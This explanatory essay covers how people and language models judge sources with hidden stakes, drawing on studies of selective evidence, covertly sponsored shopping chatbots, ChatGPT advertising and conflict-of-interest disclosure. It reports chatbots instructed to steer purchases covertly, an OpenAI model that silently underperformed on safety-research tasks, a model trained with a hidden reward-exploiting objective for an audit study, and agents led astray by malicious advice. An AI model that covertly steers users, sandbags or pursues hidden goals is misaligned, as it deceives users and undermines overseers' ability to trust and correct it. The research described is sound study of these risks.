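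xAI did not name the person responsible. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa himself, but that doesn't show that he ordered the change. People noticed it because Grok brought up the subject where it didn't belong. If the change had affected only questions about South Africa, many users might have taken the answers for the model's own assessment of the evidence.

In July 2025, users found that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that when someone asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to align with the company. If this explanation is right, nobody had told Grok to adopt its owner's views. Publishing Grok's instructions would have exposed the May change but not this behavior.

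### Misleading with true statements

A source with a hidden stake can mislead without lying. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

Suppose ten people tried cream A, and a researcher describes three who got better. Each person had an 80% chance of improving if the cream works and a 40% chance if it doesn't, because sore backs often get better by themselves. Before hearing about the three, the man thinks the cream is as likely to work as not. If the researcher picked them at random, their recovery is 2³ = 8 times as likely with a cream that works, so he should now think there is an 89% chance that it does. But if she looked for three successes to describe, she would almost certainly have found them with a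 good cream, and would have found them 83% of the time with a useless one, so he should put the chance at only 55%.

Her report is true either way, but a listener who doesn't know who funds her has little reason to ask how she chose the patients. The number of patients she chose from also matters. With five instead of ten, three hand-picked successes would justify a belief of 0.75. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested a theory of how an informed sender picks verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and their experiment confirmed its main qualitative predictions.

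Fang and colleagues compared two simulated listeners. The credulous one assumed that speakers wanted to inform it. It learned quickly from cooperative speakers, but selective ones easily misled it. The vigilant one considered what else the speaker could have said, and came closer to the truth even when the speaker only wanted to persuade. However, it learned more slowly from cooperative speakers than the credulous one did. These results come from a model, so they show what careful listeners could achieve rather than what people do.

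*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) explains how suspicion can even make favourable evidence backfire. A speaker who wants to persuade will use her strongest evidence, so if she offers only weak evidence, she probably has nothing better. If the man knows that ten people tried the cream and that the researcher would have described everyone who improved, he can infer from three successes that the other seven people did not improve. The probability that the cream works then falls below 1%.

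In a randomized experiment, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) found that falsehoods were no more persuasive than selected facts (*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*). Checking whether each statement is true is therefore not enough. A listener could also become suspicious when all the evidence points the same way, but people don't seem to use this clue well. In the *Too Good to Be True* experiments, a lot of one-sided evidence could be misleading, as with fake customer reviews, and participants generally made poor decisions.

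### Guessing a rectangle from a misleading informant

*Inferring the truth from deception* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2023) tested how well people learn from informants who choose their evidence. Participants guessed the size and position of a rectangle on a 10 × 10 grid. A fictional informant, Ellie, gave them four clues, each truthfully identifying a point as inside or outside the rectangle.

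There were four versions of Ellie. The helpful one earned more when the participant's guess was closer to the truth, and the random one just labelled points that a computer had picked. The other two earned more when the guess was further from the truth. One knew the participant was aware of this, so she gave clues that revealed as little as possible. The other thought the participant trusted her, so she gave clues that suggested the wrong rectangle.

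Some participants read a story about Ellie's aims, while others had to infer them from her clues. The first experiment had 798 participants. The second had 804, who also saw the true rectangle after every other round. At the end, everyone said whether the clues had been helpful, random, misleading or uninformative. The table shows how many identified the informant correctly.

| Informant | Read the story | Read the story and saw true rectangles | Clues only | Clues and true rectangles |
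|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 82% | 94% | 46% | 76% |
| Random | 64% | 51% | 30% | 30% |
| Misleading | 83% | 81% | 5% | 3% |
| Uninformative | 89% | 82% | 47% | 47% |

The researchers accepted either of those two answers for the misleading and uninformative informants, so random guessing would have been right half the time. Yet almost nobody recognized the misleading informant from her clues, even after seeing some of the true rectangles. Her clues apparently looked like a helpful person's, as intended.

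People who knew that an informant was unhelpful still didn't know how to adjust for it. With a helpful informant, the best guess is the smallest rectangle that fits the clues. With an unhelpful one, people should usually have considered larger rectangles, but most kept drawing small ones. After seeing some true rectangles, they drew larger ones but still treated the clues as if the informant had given them at random. Many said they had just guessed. The task was unfamiliar, and the researchers' calculations probably exaggerated how far people's guesses should have differed by assuming that people found every rectangle equally likely at the start.

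In *Practicing deception does not make you better at handling it* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2024), participants who had played the deceptive informant still struggled to work out the strategy when someone used it on them. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) conclude in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* that people in this task assumed helpful intent unless they got explicit feedback, and did not adjust enough even then. People also had trouble learning from the random informant, especially if they had been an informant themselves. Assuming helpfulness therefore leaves people exposed to indifferent sources as well as deceptive ones.

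### Shopping assistants with a secret sponsor

Several experiments have given chatbots an undisclosed interest in what people buy. Werner and colleagues had participants make a hypothetical choice between two products after talking to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4. The assistant was instructed to steer them toward one product without their noticing, but not to lie. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product.

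About 61% of participants noticed the steering. It had a stronger effect on those who didn't notice, but it also significantly affected those who did. The study compared steering toward one product with steering toward the other, so it doesn't show how many people would have suspected an impartial assistant of steering. Some of the 61% may just distrust shopping assistants in general.

People noticed much less in the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 Americans chose from a catalogue of more than 5,000 titles. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The table's score for identifying promoted books is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant noticed no bias.

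| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identification score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that put sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

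Switching from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade. A chatbot that hid its aim sold fewer sponsored books than one that didn't. It also tailored its praise to the reader less often and described rival books more fairly. This supports the earlier suggestion that covert persuaders have to argue more gently.

The chatbots misled people mostly by being selective about what they said. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of unsponsored ones. The tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats about the unsponsored books and describing them flatly. This is a correlation, since the chatbots chose their own tactics, but it suggests that a shopper should look at what a chatbot says about the products it doesn't recommend.

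After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of people who would rather keep their book than take a $1 bonus fell by only about five percentage points. This small drop offers limited reassurance because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random. Those books were probably about as good as the others, so a reader steered toward one lost little, while a patient steered toward a higher dose could lose much more.

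People can also notice a product without realizing that someone is advertising it. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a chatbot advertised products an average of 7.87 times per conversation. Depending on the version they used, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands in its answers, but fewer recognized them as advertising. Some asked follow-up questions about the brands.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

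Researchers wrote the sponsors' instructions in these experiments, so the results don't show that any major chatbot company secretly sells its answers. OpenAI openly sells advertisements that appear alongside ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it began testing the advertisements on 9 February 2026 with logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans. The company said that advertisements did not influence the answers and that it kept conversations private from advertisers.

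ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and it was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of countries at 83, and the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

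Conversations with a chatbot can affect the advertisements a user sees even when they are kept private from advertisers. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns, and the system then runs auctions and places the advertisements. This need not affect the answers, but OpenAI now earns more when users show an interest in buying things. That incentive belongs to the company behind the chatbot, and a user can't tell from an answer whether the company has kept it from influencing what the chatbot says.

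OpenAI's promise of independence is still some evidence, because the company, unlike the chatbot, has a reputation to lose if somebody shows that it broke its word. Other evidence is weaker. OpenAI (2026) reported that the test had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, which suggests the advertisements didn't put users off. But trust wouldn't fall if users failed to notice a bias, so this result can't show that the answers were unbiased. In the e-book experiments, people who talked to a persuasive chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search engine.

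In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking on an advertisement. The label discloses the commercial interest at the start, as it did with the labelled chatbot that still sold sponsored books to more than half of its users. Anthropic, by contrast, decided to keep its Claude chatbot free of advertisements, according to the newsletter article *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*.

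### Why disclosure may not help

Revealing a hidden stake, the obvious remedy, can leave listeners worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students estimate the value of the coins in a jar. The students saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, while an adviser who could study it closely suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the student's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Some students whose adviser had this reason to exaggerate learned about it.

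Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those with a reason to exaggerate suggested about $20 when the students didn't know about that reason and about $24 when they did. Students who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors than students who didn't know, and their advisers earned more.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore give two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. They may also feel that a listener who has been warned has less right to honest advice. Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, and they don't know how much to subtract.

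The earlier cream example shows why they should subtract so much. When an adviser with a bonus cared equally about her own interests and the buyer's (λ = 0.5), the buyer's belief in her recommendation should have been 0.67. If disclosing the bonus eases her conscience and λ falls to 0.3, that belief should be only 0.53. A buyer who adjusts correctly for the bonus but still assumes λ = 0.5 will believe her too much.

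In 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported that disclosing a conflict of interest could make people trust an adviser less and yet feel more pressure to follow her advice, because refusing would suggest that they thought her corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. People probably worry less about offending a chatbot, so this pressure may matter less with one.

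Disclosure can work better by changing what advisers do beforehand. In 2014, Sah and Loewenstein reported that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. A company might likewise turn down a sponsor it would be embarrassed to name.

The e-book experiments help separate the two problems that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found. The warning and labels hardly changed how the chatbots behaved, although some chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Greater exaggeration therefore can't explain why the labels had so little effect. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored but didn't take that into account when judging the chatbot's arguments. That would fit the earlier experiments with a bank's chatbot and a campaign's chatbot, in which knowing who had a stake seemed to help people less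 than knowing how that stake shaped the advice.

### Mistaking a motive for a mistake, and the reverse

When people can't see a source's stake, they may blame poor work on a lack of ability when it has another cause. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models, without saying so, did worse work on some tasks that researchers framed as safety research, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work.

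People can also suspect a motive where there was none. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way of securing communications, depends on mathematical curves that many users share. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the "seed" numbers used to generate some of the curves for a US standard adopted in 2000, but it did not explain where the seeds came from. Some people suspected that the agency had hidden a backdoor, a weakness that would let it read other people's messages. The procedure for turning a seed into a curve kept the NSA from picking a curve directly, but the agency could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

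The suspicion was understandable, because the NSA intercepts communications and so had an obvious motive. But the motive and the missing explanation showed only that the agency might have cheated. An NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, but people who searched for the phrase did not find it.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had traced the seeds, in under half an hour, to an ordinary random number generator that took its starting point from the clock. This makes a backdoor much less plausible, because someone searching for a weak curve would have needed to try many seeds rather than accept what the generator produced. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result without having to decide whether to trust the NSA or Anthropic.

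## Checks that do not depend on reading a motive

Chatbot users can rarely check an answer as completely as Valsorda checked the origin of the seeds. But they can consider how often the chatbot has been right before, compare its answer with other evidence, or rely on someone who has tested the chatbot. These checks can reveal a wrong answer whether the source was paid to give it or made a mistake.

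### Track records

It takes many checked answers to show that a source is reliable. A source that is wrong one time in ten still has about a 12% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly, and that chance drops below 5% only at 29 questions. For a source that is wrong one time in a hundred, it drops below 5% only at 299 questions, and few people will check that many answers about drug doses, for example.

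Feedback has a strong effect when people get it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some also saw signs of the chatbot's confidence or its sources. These additions slightly changed what people thought of the chatbot at first, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. This was an easy case, with one answer and a clear verdict. Feedback helped less in Zonca and colleagues' experiment, where people had to keep track of seven advisers.

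Users also have to notice errors before they can learn from them. In a separate survey of 1,000 American users, Warren and colleagues found that 81% remembered getting at least one false answer from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. The other 19% may have received no false answers, or they may have believed the ones they got.

Even a long record is a poor guide if the next question is of a different kind. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) reports 18,972 examples of how people generalize from a model's answer to one question to its likely answer to another, using questions from 79 tasks. For most pairs of questions, seeing the first answer did not change what people expected of the second. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a comparison from the same research, in which people were good at predicting a human's performance on one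 task from his performance on another, but poor at doing so for a language model. It also describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that a model would find hard what humans find hard.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) calls this uneven ability "jagged". Users can't tell in advance where a model is weak, and a small change in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a chatbot is right 99% of the time about common drugs and 60% of the time about rare ones, and 95% of a user's questions are about common drugs. He will see it get about 97% of his questions right, and may expect the same accuracy for a rare drug. A separate record for rare drugs would correct that expectation, but he would first have to suspect that the chatbot's accuracy differs between the two.

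### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The man with the bad back doesn't know the right dose, but he can ask the chatbot for its reasons and sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether these help. They gave 308 Americans eight hard yes-or-no questions, each with a reply from "Theta", a fictional model that was right half the time. Each reply included an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

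The last two columns of the table are calculated from these results. They show how often people would answer correctly with a model that is right half the time, as Theta was, and with one that is right 90% of the time, assuming people treated its replies in the same way.

| Reply included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People right, 50% accurate model | People right, 90% accurate model |
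|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed with the bare answer more often when it was wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The researchers got the false explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and it gave plausible reasons. Sources were more useful because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. An explanation from a very accurate model may still be worth having, since it will usually persuade people of something true.

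Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83% of those that had consistent ones. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference. Most people still accepted an answer they could have rejected with simple arithmetic.

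A user can also look for contradictions by asking the same question again in a new conversation. This would have exposed DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday, but it won't expose an error that a model repeats every time, such as one caused by a common misconception in its training text or an instruction from a sponsor.

### How often people open the sources

Readers can't use links to catch an error unless they open them. In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. This difference may be partly because careful people open more links. The sources were real and relevant, but most people who opened one still gave the wrong answer.

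People seem to open links even less often in everyday use. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside Google's AI-written summary in 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary. Yet in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 33% of people who had seen such summaries said they always or often clicked the links. The two studies covered different countries and counted different things, but the gap is so large that people probably overestimate how much they check.

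Context makes some difference to whether people check sources. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that people who click through to news sites from chatbots are more likely than search users to say they do so to verify the news. But in Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), 12 students opened few of the references even though the researchers had asked them to judge whether the answers were accurate. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but students clicked on only about 12% of them. Most of the students were still very satisfied with the answers.

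Unopened links can make an answer look better supported than it is. Some of Theta's users said that links made its answers more credible, and one person Warren and colleagues interviewed took links as a sign that the chatbot had done research. Yet *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy, and it cites other research in which citations often failed to support the claims beside them. The number of references may not reflect effort either. In Ouyang and Narechania's tests in July 2025, Claude gave exactly ten references every time, which they attribute to a fixed setting. The man should open a link and look for the dose on the page.

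### Second opinions

Comparing several chatbots was among the least common checks in Warren and colleagues' survey. Two language models may have learned from much of the same text and may repeat the same errors, so a second chatbot may not catch the first one's mistakes as often as a second doctor would.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first set, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the second, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Better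 models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement on wrong answers. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote provided no way to tell which one.

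Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors are independent, both will be right 64% of the time, and they will agree on a wrong answer 1.3% of the time. An answer they agree on is therefore 98% likely to be right.

Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They will both be right 70% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 6% of the time. An answer they agree on is then 92% likely to be right, so the chance of error is about four times as high as before.

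Disagreement is more informative than agreement, so a second chatbot is more useful for raising doubts than for settling them. In the same example, if the second model disagrees with the first, the chance that the first is right falls from 80% to 42%. A user who looked further whenever the models disagreed would catch 70% of the first model's errors.

A second chatbot may reveal a sponsor's influence, because a sponsor who pays one company probably hasn't paid its rival. It is less likely to reveal a mistake that both models learned from the same websites, and its answer may be just as flattering if the user repeats a leading question. The leaflet in the paracetamol box is a better second opinion because its figure doesn't come from a language model.

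### Testing, audits and liability

A tester who asks hundreds of questions can find a pattern that no single user would see. Suppose a tester who knew which books were sponsored sent 100 shoppers to the e-book chatbot that hid its aim in Salvi and colleagues' experiments. About 41 of them would choose a sponsored book. With an impartial chatbot, the number should be about 20, give or take 4, so the difference would be very hard to explain by luck. A tester who didn't know the sponsors could still look for publishers whose books this chatbot recommended much more often than rival chatbots did.

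Outside tests can also measure competence on the questions that matter to a particular user, as the Colombian test does for lawyers there. But a test covers only the system the tester sees. An operator can add secret instructions to a model after it has passed every test, and a company can design a product to behave better when it is being tested. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

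Auditors can find more if they can look inside a system. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to give the kinds of answers it had learned reward models overrate. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth failed to discover it when limited to questioning the model, much as an ordinary user would.

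This is encouraging for audits, but it offers little hope to users who want to find a hidden objective by asking clever questions. The experiment involved only one model, though, and the teams knew they were looking for something suspicious. Auditors of a commercial chatbot would also need the company to give them access.

Liability gives a company a stake in being right, whereas disclosure rules tell the user about a stake the company already has. A company that has to pay for the harm caused by a wrong dose is in a similar position to the adviser who earned her bonus only if the cream worked.

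Strict liability is especially relevant to errors without a motive, because an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was dishonest or careless. A 2024 European Union directive applies strict product liability to software, including AI systems. But under the directive, information as such is not a product, so courts may have to decide whether a wrong dose is a defect in the software or bad information.

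Liability also depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to its source. A doctor who treats a patient for liver damage may never learn that a chatbot recommended the dose. Air Canada's passenger could trace his loss more easily because he knew what the chatbot had told him and how much money he had lost.

### Language models as listeners

People can also leave the checking to a language model that reads web pages and advice. A dishonest seller then has to mislead the model instead of the person, so the model's vigilance matters.

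Wu and colleagues tested this in three experiments. The first adapted Watson and Morgan's comparison of advice with spying, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models moved further toward an answer they had "spied" than toward one offered as advice, as people do. Wu and colleagues put the human figures at 37% for spied answers and 34% for advice, a small difference. Writing out their reasoning first made the models easier to influence, and they moved more than 60% of the way in three of the four conditions.

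The second experiment used Oktar and colleagues' stories about advisers with different bonuses, along with their Bayesian model. The answers of four large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B) correlated with people's at 0.92–0.94 and with the Bayesian model's predictions at 0.79–0.91. Three models trained to reason at length before answering had lower correlations, at 0.64–0.86 with people and 0.33–0.72 with the Bayesian model. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the Bayesian model was 0.79 when it was the one receiving the advice. When it was helping a user who had received the advice, the correlation was −0.14, and it showed no sign of taking the advisers' motives into account.

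The third experiment used the sponsored segments of 300 real YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the sponsorship to the channel. Their quality ratings correlated with the Bayesian model's predictions at less than 0.2. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but none exceeded 0.32. The models did better with short segments than with long ones, which suggests other details distracted them.

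This experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show that people would do better. The videos may also have made high correlations harder to get, because every speaker was advertising something and their motives probably varied less than those of the strangers and romantic partners in the stories. Still, a model that can reason about a $100 bonus in a short story evidently can't be relied on to do the same with a real advertisement.

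Newer models have similar problems when they act on a user's behalf. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best deal from listings that included a scam, and pick the code that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5, which knew the right answers, gave the models either helpful or malicious advice.

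Without advice, the models succeeded on 67–74% of the tasks on average. Malicious advice reduced the success rate by about 41 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by about 20. The models that did best without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. The study used only 24 different tasks, four of them involving websites, so the results for individual models are less certain than the overall pattern. It also didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which may do better.

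The models often followed bad advice even though they could usually tell it from good advice when the researchers asked them directly. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions the malicious adviser recommended at −0.47 on average, and those the helpful adviser recommended at 0.54.

Robinson and colleagues therefore built a "vigilance harness", a program that hides the adviser's words from the model while it makes its own choice. The program extracts the action that the adviser recommends and has the model estimate that action's value without seeing the advice. It uses this estimate to update a score for the adviser, and follows her recommendation over the model's own choice only if her score is higher than the model's estimated ability at the task.

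For example, if the adviser's score starts at 0.5 and the model gives her suggestion a value of −0.5, the score falls to 0.44. A suggestion with a value of 0.54 raises it to 0.57, still too low to overrule a model whose estimated ability is 0.7. The shopping and coding tasks required only one decision, so a helpful adviser often had no chance to raise her score enough to overrule the model.

The harness raised success under malicious advice by 36 percentage points, and a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative raised it by 18. They also reduced success under helpful advice, by 17 and 16 points respectively.

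The harness works the same way whatever the reason for the bad advice. An honest adviser who keeps making mistakes will lose influence just as a malicious one does, provided that the model identifies her suggestions as harmful. If the model has no accurate figure for a drug's safe dose, it can't identify a dangerous recommendation, and it needs a reliable source just as the man does.
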